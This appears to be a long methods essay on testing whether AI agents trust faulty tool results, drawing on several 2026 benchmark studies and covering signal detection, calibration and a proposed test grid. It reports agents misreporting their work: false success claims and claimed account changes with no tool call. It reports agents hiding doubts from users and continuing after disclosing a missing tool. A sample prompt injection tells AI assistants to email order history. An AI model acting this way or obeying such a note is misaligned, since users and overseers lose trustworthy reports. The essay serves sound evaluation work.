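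A trust evaluation needs more than a right-or-wrong score. Sethi and colleagues point out that many tool-use benchmarks give a truthful failure report the same score as a made-up value. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes models that received a corrupted calculator result and later used a different number, often the correct one, without mentioning the fault. Even when the answer is right, the user doesn't learn that the calculator is broken. Runs that end early because of a step limit or a server failure also need their own label.

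### Choosing the faults

Testers can find realistic faults in logs and incident reports. In Singh and colleagues' audit, for example, a wrapper for the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, without the "No Results Posted" notice that the website shows. Testers should also vary how plausible the wrong values are and report each level separately, because plausibility greatly affected adoption in Yang and colleagues' search tests.

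Two other choices are whether the fault produces an error message and whether it persists when the agent repeats the call. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the ToolMaze benchmark around these choices in *When Tools Fail*. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, most of which chain several calls. Each task has a fault-free version and four faulty ones, making 2,000 cases. An explicit fault returns an error code, while an implicit one returns a well-formed wrong result. Either kind can be transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent. The faulty responses are fixed, so every model receives the same ones.

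An agent recovers by repeating the call after a transient fault, switching tools after a permanent one, or stopping if no other tool can do the job. The table shows how often agents recovered from a fault they encountered, averaged over nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

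Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that generated the implicit faults to make each one detectable by common sense, without an outside check. Their examples include a price of −$50, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, and a completed booking with no confirmation number. If some faults were subtler than intended, the bottom row understates the agents' judgment.

The warning helped some models greatly. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with a transient implicit fault from 6.75% to 43.25%. However, Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on the faulty versions, so we can't tell whether it also made agents reject good results.

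Whether the agent has another way to get the answer matters just as much. With the standard prompt and a permanent explicit fault, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 68% of tasks that had a direct substitute for the broken tool, but on 5% of those with no substitute, where the correct response was to stop. The standard prompt instructed agents to complete every sub-task and didn't mention stopping, which probably explains part of the gap. The prompt for a test of whether an agent will stop should include that stopping is allowed.

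### Following a bad value through later steps

A final score doesn't show where a bad value went. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked where bad values went in 327 retail tasks that each require at least five tool calls. The agent must search 1,665 tools for the ones it needs. Some runs replaced needed tools with broken or misleading ones, but always left at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% with no replacements to 11.4% when only the longest route remained.

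In a closer look at four models, agents never passed the text of an explicit error to a later call. This is unsurprising, because an error message rarely looks like the order number or product name that the next call needs. When a broken tool returned a wrong value with no error, agents passed the value on in 42.2% of cases overall, 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The 42.2% figure is more useful, since each reuse makes the original fault harder to trace.

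The models also failed in different ways. When tools had been replaced, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failed runs, excluding formatting errors, by saying that it couldn't determine the answer. Llama 3.3 70B ended 71.7% of its failures with an unsupported value. Accuracy counts both as errors, and giving up was an error here because there was still a way to reach the answer. But a user is much better off with GPT-5.4's response, so a trust evaluation should count the two separately.

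### Good results that look wrong

An agent can also fail by ignoring a good result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model is likely to remember, such as an old share price, and the agent should report the tool's value. Another 250 tasks need no tool, and an agent fails them if it calls one anyway.

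The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of the 750 tasks. It never made a valid call in 11.8% and ignored the result in 1.7%. Llama 3.1 70B ignored 11.2% of results and Llama 3.1 8B ignored 30.4%, while no model outside that family ignored more than 5.5%. The 70B model also called tools on 78% of the questions that needed none, and the 8B model on 98%, so a model that calls tools often may still ignore their results.

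The labels for ignored results are somewhat uncertain. Soni combined the votes of a simple rule and two judging models, and the three agreed less on this label than on skipped calls. The rule checks whether the answer contains the expected value, so it can mislabel a paraphrased result as ignored.

In both Soni's ToolFailBench tasks and Yang and colleagues' test of plausible search errors, a tool returns a believable value that conflicts with the model's memory. Following the tool is right in ToolFailBench but wrong in the search test, so no agent could reliably pass both unless the evidence differed. A test set should therefore include both kinds of conflict and give the agent evidence to settle each one, such as a date on the result or an independent source to query.

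### Faults the agent could not have discovered

For each faulty case, the tester should write down the evidence that would expose the fault, either in the result or from a call the agent could make. If no such evidence exists, the agent can't tell the faulty version from the fault-free one, so the right response to both is the same.

These cases measure exposure, which is how often bad data from a tool would reach users even if the agent did everything it could. Including them in a score for misplaced trust would count the tool's faults against the agent.

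*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to act on a record, believing that only one fits. If the lookup returns every match, or one match and the total number of matches, the agent can act when there is one and ask when there are two. A lookup that returns only the first match gives the same kind of result in both cases, so an agent that knows about the limit should ask every time. If the tool's description doesn't mention the limit, the agent has no reason to suspect a second match, and the test measures the interface more than the agent. Testers should therefore check tool descriptions as well as results when deciding what an agent could have known.

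An agent may check for a fault by repeating a call or querying another source, so the simulated tools must respond consistently to any follow-up call, not just return one edited result.

### How a test set can mislead

If every result in a test is faulty, an agent that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Including good results as controls prevents this, but a test set that is half faulty can still misrepresent which errors are most common in everyday use. Suppose an agent accepts 20% of faulty results and rejects 5% of good ones. In the half-faulty set, 80% of its errors are faulty results that it accepted. If only 1% of results in real use are faulty, about 96% of its errors are good results that it rejected.

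Real fault rates vary widely, from about a third of the tool results in Sehgal and colleagues' harness to a tiny fraction of the web pages in Khodayari and colleagues' search. A tester should therefore measure the agent's behaviour on good and bad results separately, then weight the two sets of rates by an estimate of how often the tool returns bad results. An agent that meets many faults in one session may become more suspicious, so each case needs a fresh session.

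A check can look better than it is when its designer also writes the faults used to test it. For example, the rules that Panthi and Abdelfattah's program learned did much worse on faults written by someone who hadn't seen the rules than on ToolMaze's faults. Someone who doesn't know how the checks work should therefore write some of the test cases.

Sometimes the fault never reaches the agent. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested whether cutting tool output at 30,000 bytes affected coding agents and found no effect. But the logs had saved at most 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether any output had exceeded the limit, and the test couldn't show whether cutting output does harm. ToolMaze avoids this problem by computing its recovery rate only from runs in which the agent encountered the fault. Its harness also plants the fault in whichever of several equivalent tools the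 agent chooses first.

Running each case only once can also mislead. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 tasks five times each. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks received scores in more than one band across the five runs. A difference between the halves of a pair could therefore be due to chance unless the tester runs each half several times.

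### What graders miss in a transcript

Testers often have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this method on 9,876 runs of customer-service agents in tau2-bench, which checks the final state of a simulated database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these, the agent's last message claimed it had completed an action, such as a refund, which Advani calls a false success. In another 753, the agent admitted it hadn't finished, and the rest were ambiguous.

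Five models judged a sample of the transcripts, using five different prompts. Advani measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing would give 50%, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 65%. Giving judges the task's full requirements didn't raise the best score. Reviewing the 10% of runs that the best judge rated most likely to have failed would catch only 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for runs picked at random.

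Advani argues that judges mistake confident language for evidence of success. The better evidence for this is that four of the five judges did at least slightly better without the agent's closing message. Judges also rated transcripts with confident claims as more complete than transcripts in which agents admitted failure, but this is weak support because an admission of failure makes the judge's decision easy.

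A simple classifier based on word patterns found 72% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, but half of its flags were false alarms. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a builder would need labelled examples from their own application.

The study may underestimate current judges, because the newest one it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the false successes may also be less blatant than they sound, because Advani identified them by looking for phrases such as "successfully" in failed runs. An agent could have issued the refund it claimed but made a mistake elsewhere in the task.

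Grading an agent's actions from the state of the simulated system is still safer, but the grader has to read that state directly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark whose tool reports that every change to a record succeeded, although by design it changes nothing. The grader accepts this message as evidence, so the benchmark's success rate measures only how often the agent sent the right request.

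Someone has to read the reply to judge whether the agent warned the user. A model can help with this, but the tester should check its labels against a person's. In Advani's study, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 83.5% of failed runs, while the phrase search agreed on 91.5%.

### A proposed test grid

No published benchmark seems to score completeness, freshness and injected content together, though one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a busy field. *AgentAudit* (2026) comes close, scoring whether an injection has changed the agent's instructions and whether a tool's output matches a hidden correct answer. But it appears to have no separate scores for completeness and freshness, and its score for a tool's output measures the tool, not the agent's trust in it.

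The grid below is an untested proposal. It sorts the test cases by the three properties and by whether the agent can discover the fault. The numbers in brackets are counts of matched pairs, and the examples describe the faulty half of each pair.

| Property | Visible in the result | Found by a further call | Undiscoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The text breaks off halfway through an order (60) | 20 orders with no total, but a counting tool returns 340 (60) | 20 of 340 orders with no total, and no way to count or fetch more (20) |
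| Freshness | A stock count dated last week for an item that sells daily (60) | An undated stock count, but the sales log shows later sales (60) | An undated, outdated stock count and no other source (20) |
| Injected content | A delivery note tells AI assistants to email the order history (60) | A note imitates a shop rule, but the rulebook has no such rule (60) | A note imitates a shop rule, and the agent has no rulebook (20) |

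The grid has 420 pairs, or 840 cases. With 60 pairs in a cell, the 95% interval around a rate extends at most about 13 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish an agent that accepts 20% of bad results from one that accepts 50%, but not to rank two similar agents. The 420 good results allow a tighter estimate of how often the agent needlessly rejects a good result. If it rejects none of them, the true rate is probably below about 0.7%.

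The undiscoverable cells can be smaller because they also check the test itself. The agent should treat both versions in each pair alike. If it consistently treats them differently, the faulty version probably contains an accidental clue, and the tester should look for the same clue in the other cells.

The 60 pairs in each completeness or freshness cell can be split into three groups of 20. In the first group, the fault is transient and the agent should repeat the call. In the second, the fault is permanent but there is another route to the answer, which the agent should use. In the third, the fault is permanent and there is no other route, so the agent should report what is missing or out of date. For injected content, the agent should always ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task, so those 60 pairs can vary in how closely the planted note resembles a legitimate one.

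Someone who hasn't seen the checks should write roughly a third of the faults. Running every case five times would take 4,200 runs. A builder who can't do that many should cut repeats before cutting pairs, because running five different cases once each gives more information about other cases than running one case five times.

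## Scoring whether trust matches reliability

Suppose two agents each receive 100 good tool results and 100 matched bad ones. Accepting a result means using it in an answer or action. Agent A accepts 95 good results and 60 bad ones, and Agent B accepts 60 good results and 25 bad ones. B looks safer because it accepts fewer than half as many bad results, but it also refuses 40 good ones, while A refuses only 5.

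A tester should report both acceptance rates, but these alone don't distinguish caution from judgment. They also don't cover what the agent told the user or how much checking it did.

### Telling good results from bad ones

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates judgment from caution. Let H be the share of good results that the agent accepts and F the share of bad ones. The measure of judgment is d-prime:

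d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.645. For agent A, d′ is 1.645 − 0.253, or about 1.39. For agent B, it is 0.253 − (−0.674), or about 0.93. A is therefore better at telling good results from bad ones, although it accepts more of both. An agent that accepts both kinds equally often scores 0, however cautious it is.

A second number, the bias c, measures caution:

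c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A's bias is −0.95, which means that it leans towards accepting, and B's is 0.21, which means that it leans slightly towards refusing.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used these measures to test how seven models respond when a user disputes their answer. One remedy was to tell the models to change an answer only if re-checking supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted correct objections from 99% to 38%. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna more reluctant to give in to anyone and didn't improve d′. The study is about users' claims, but a prompt that makes an agent suspicious of its tools could have the same effect. A tester who measured only F would mistake that effect for better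 judgment.

d′ is unreliable when an agent accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) gives a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. An agent that accepts all 20 of 20 good results then gets z = 1.98, and one that accepts all 100 of 100 gets 2.58. Part of a very high d′ can therefore come from the size of the test. The formula also assumes that the agent's impressions of good and bad results are equally spread out, which Basta and colleagues did not test.

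If the agent gives each result a score, such as the probability that it is good, the tester can use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that a random good result gets a higher score than a random bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC doesn't need the assumption about spread, but where that assumption holds, A's d′ corresponds to an AUC of 84% and B's to 74%. The AUC doesn't measure what the agent does with its scores, so an agent that ranks every good result above every bad one gets 100% even if it then uses them all.

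### Risk, coverage and the cost of errors

The harm to users depends on how often the tool fails, but d′ and the AUC do not. Risk is the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, and coverage is the share of tasks that get an answer. The table assumes that good results lead to right answers and bad results to wrong ones.

| Share of results that are bad | A: risk and coverage | B: risk and coverage | B is cheaper if using a bad result costs more than |
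|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% at 95% | 0.4% at 60% | 99 times refusing a good one |
| 5% | 3.2% at 93% | 2.1% at 58% | 19 times |
| 20% | 13.6% at 88% | 9.4% at 53% | 4 times |

At a 5% fault rate, 10,000 results would include 9,500 good ones and 500 bad ones. A would use 300 of the bad ones and B would use 125, so B prevents 175 errors. B also refuses 3,325 more good results than A, or 19 for each error it prevents.

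Comparing the agents only with each other leaves out two simpler policies, using every result and refusing every result. At the same fault rate, using every result does the least harm if using a bad result is less than about 2.4 times as harmful as refusing a good one. Refusing every result does the least harm if that ratio is above about 46. Agent B is therefore the best of the four choices only when the ratio is between 19 and 46.

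A stricter version of A might be better than B at any ratio. A's d′ implies that with a threshold strict enough to accept only 25% of bad results, A would still accept about 76% of good ones, compared with B's 60%. A builder could try a stricter prompt or a rule in the harness, then rerun the test, since the change might also affect how well the agent tells good results from bad ones.

An agent can have low risk because it rarely answers, as with SilentGuard's withheld counts. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends dividing the number of undetected errors by the number of all cases, including those the system declined. By that measure, A makes undetected errors on 3.0% of tasks and B on 1.25%. This measure still rewards refusals, so coverage has to be reported with it.

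If an agent gives confidence scores, the tester can compute risk at every threshold and plot it against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary, with lower values better. Confident errors raise the area most. Among 100 answers, a single error adds about 0.052 if it is the agent's most confident answer and 0.0001 if it is the least confident. If risk is computed by dividing errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, the most confident error adds only 0.01. A builder who knows the acceptable risk can report the coverage at that risk instead of the area.

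### Calibration of stated confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

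Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first always states 70% confidence. The second states 95% confidence on 60 answers and gets 54 of them right, then states 30% on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 50% |
| 95% or 30% | 0.07 | 0.156 | 79% |

The first agent has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant confidence. With the second agent, a harness could withhold the 40 doubtful answers and cut the risk from 30% to 10%.

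The Brier score favours the second agent because it combines calibration with the ability to sort answers:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here uses squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers in each bin differs from the overall share, and uncertainty depends only on that overall share. The second agent's score is 0.0055 − 0.06 + 0.21, or about 0.156. The first agent has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21.

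*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports this pattern in small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 after recalibration, and a score based on agreement among ten sampled answers had an ECE of 0.070. Judged by ECE alone, stated confidence looks like the better signal, but the agreement score had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

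The Brier score can mislead too, because it also reflects accuracy. An agent that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores 0.0099, which looks excellent, even though it is just as confident when it is wrong. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore reports both ECE and the Brier score. The AUC is a useful third measure.

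Stated confidence also depends on how the tester asks for it. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five verbal labels, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.13. ECE also depends on the number of bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), going from 10 to 20 bins changed GPT-5.2's ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because most of the model's ratings were 90, 95 or 100. A report should include the exact question and the number of bins.

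### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) tested whether tools make an agent overconfident. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained in tool use. The table shows average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

| Tool and question set | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
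|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives the agent error messages, while a search nearly always returns something, which the agent mistakes for support. This is plausible but untested. The search questions were about facts and the code questions about maths, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Even with code, the model was about 88% confident in wrong answers. The comparison also covers only one small model, so a builder should measure confidence separately for each tool rather than assume that search will raise it and code will lower it.

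The researchers then trained search agents with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. One reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on a separate set of factual questions from 0.610 to 0.027, but accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%. This reward gave right and wrong answers the same score when the agent reported zero confidence, so the agent could give up on hard questions without a penalty. A version that always rewarded right answers more than wrong ones reduced ECE only to 0.192 but raised accuracy to 36.6%. Reports of ECE should therefore include accuracy.

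### Correcting confidence with a model judge

A harness can also correct an agent's stated confidence using its past record. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) does this with a model judge that rates past outputs for correctness, informativeness and consistency. TrustBench then uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down, to map stated confidence to the judge's ratings. If past outputs with 90% confidence averaged a rating of 0.6, the harness treats the agent's next "90%" as 0.6.

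Before each action, TrustBench combines this corrected confidence, weighted 0.3, with a score from other checks, weighted 0.7. These checks include whether the citations are valid and the information is recent. For example, a corrected confidence of 0.6 and a check score of 0.8 give a total of 0.74. The harness then allows the action, issues a warning or blocks it, depending on thresholds.

Corrected confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly, while the full system cut them by 87%, so most of the protection came from the checks. Sharma and colleagues measured the reduction on actions they had already identified as harmful, so it doesn't measure how many safe actions the system would block. Using checks designed for another field, such as finance checks on medical questions, led to 25% to 35% more harm.

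The main weakness is that the correction inherits the judge's mistakes. A judge that, like Jeffries' verifiers, sees only a misleading tool result tends to accept a false answer. If an agent were 95% sure that an archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, such a judge would rate the answer highly, and the mapping would leave the overconfidence in place. The correction also can't improve how the agent's scores rank its answers. If an agent always states 90%, every answer still gets the same score after the correction.

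A builder can avoid the first problem by fitting the curve to matched test cases with known answers. Other signals may help with the second. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) calculates confidence from features of the agent's whole run instead of relying on its final statement.

### Doubt that doesn't change what the agent does

Suppose the shop agent is 60% sure that it has all of a customer's orders and pays a rebate on them anyway. Even if its confidence is calibrated, the payment has a 40% chance of being wrong. A tester therefore has to compare what the agent says about a result with what it does next.

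*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison by varying the penalty for errors. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining earned 0. Under the cost rule for using a result, an agent should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10. The paper measured how often each model's decisions matched this rule, given the model's stated confidence.

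On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, but it still answered most questions, and only 26% of its decisions matched the rule. Other models also failed to act on their doubt. When the researchers applied the rule to the stated confidence, as a harness could, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a normalised scale. The models were also overconfident, so even with the rule all ten scored below zero, and an agent that declined every question would have done better.

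The opposite mismatch also occurs. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested gave 13,121 of 15,000 answers a confidence of at least 90%. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, the models declined to answer 26.8% of those same questions. An agent that was really 90% sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering.

Confidence influences behaviour in some settings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Models declined more often when they had been less confident in an earlier round. Changing the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence made it decline less often, and lowering its confidence had the opposite effect. The models also responded when told to decline below a stated confidence level.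 Wang and colleagues gave models a penalty and left them to work out the confidence level, which may be why they saw so little response. Neither study tested agents with faulty tools, so a builder can't assume either result applies to them.

In tests with faulty tools, agents often expressed doubt about a result but relied on it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a planted search answer. They found that 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers included a warning to the user. In other tests, the agent usually expressed no doubt. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed with altered inputs but succeeded with the original ones. In 27 of them, the agent never suggested that anything might be wrong.

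Disclosure to the user needs its own score. The tester can report how often the agent warned the user and identified the problem when it used a bad result. The tester also needs to report how often the agent attached a warning to a good result, because otherwise an agent that warned about everything would get full marks.

An evaluation should score disclosure and action separately, because an agent can warn the user about a problem and still make the wrong decision. Liu and colleagues describe an AgentAbstain task in which an agent told the user that the required word-counting tool was missing, then carried out the later steps anyway. That agent should pass for disclosure and fail for action. The evaluation should also count false reports of success separately. When Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents, Ministral 8B told 20% of verified users that it had changed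 their account when it had not called the tool to do so.

Answers and actions also need separate scores. In the same study, five of the seven models never changed an account without valid verification, including some that readily abandoned correct answers under pressure.

### The cost of checking

An agent can accept all the good results and reject all the bad ones by checking everything many times. The tester should therefore count tool calls and measure time separately for good and bad results. Extra calls on good results are mostly waste, but extra calls on bad results may be how the agent found the fault.

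Some checks are wasteful even when the result is in doubt. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with scenarios in which an agent works with unreliable partners and can pay to check their work. The prompts gave all the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice and the regret, or expected extra cost, of any other.

In 32 scenarios, the best choice was not to test. Six of the seven models repeatedly tested anyway, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. Of the 108 unneeded tests across all models, 61 could not have improved the next decision, whatever the result. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

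Measuring regret also helps identify agents that respond to evidence but choose badly. In 36 pairs of scenarios with different histories, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice as it should have, but both choices were the best available in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, it bought more protection than it needed after a partner's success and still more after a failure. Agents can avoid these errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 of 324 scenarios. But real tools don't come with stated probabilities, so most builders will have to count calls and estimate regret from an assumed fault rate.

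### A minimum report

A report on an agent's trust in its tools should include at least the following:

1. Acceptance of bad results, separately for completeness, freshness and injected content, and for each type of fault. Faults that the agent couldn't have discovered belong in a separate table. For injected content, acceptance means following the planted instruction.
2. Acceptance of the matched good results, with d′ or the AUC for each property.
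3. Risk and coverage at a stated fault rate, with the reason for choosing that rate and the results at a lower and a higher one.
4. Warnings on bad and good results, false reports of success, and the calls and time spent on each kind of result.
5. If the agent states its confidence, the exact question, ECE, the Brier score, and how often its decisions match its confidence.
6. A 95% interval for every rate, clustered by task.
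7. Results for the agent alone, the harness alone, and both together.

Clustering matters because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Basta and colleagues account for this with a bootstrap: they draw questions at random with replacement, keep every conversation about each question drawn, recalculate the score, and repeat this 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the scores. For the same reason, Chu and Huang resample the 74 templates behind their scenarios. For matched pairs, the tester should draw whole pairs.

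Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a tester runs 60 tasks five times each, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.6. The 300 runs then provide about as much information as 88 independent runs (300 / (1 + 4 × 0.6)). For a rate of 50%, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either way instead of 6.

Even agent A's advantage over agent B could be due to chance. If all 400 outcomes are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.1 to 1.1. With the same acceptance rates, the tester would need about 170 good and 170 bad results per agent for the interval to exclude zero.

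The last item on the list takes three sets of runs.

| What to test | How to run it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Turn off the harness's checks | Acceptance, warnings, calls |
| Harness alone | Run the checks on saved results without a model | Detection rate, false-alarm rate, added time |
| Both together | Run the system as users will | All of these, plus risk and coverage |

The combined result can't be calculated from the other two. If the harness catches 80% of bad results and the agent alone accepts 60%, the system could use anywhere from 0% to 20% of the bad results. It would use none if the agent rejected everything the harness missed, and 20% if the agent accepted all of it. The figure would be 12% if the two checks' errors were independent, but they may miss the same faults.
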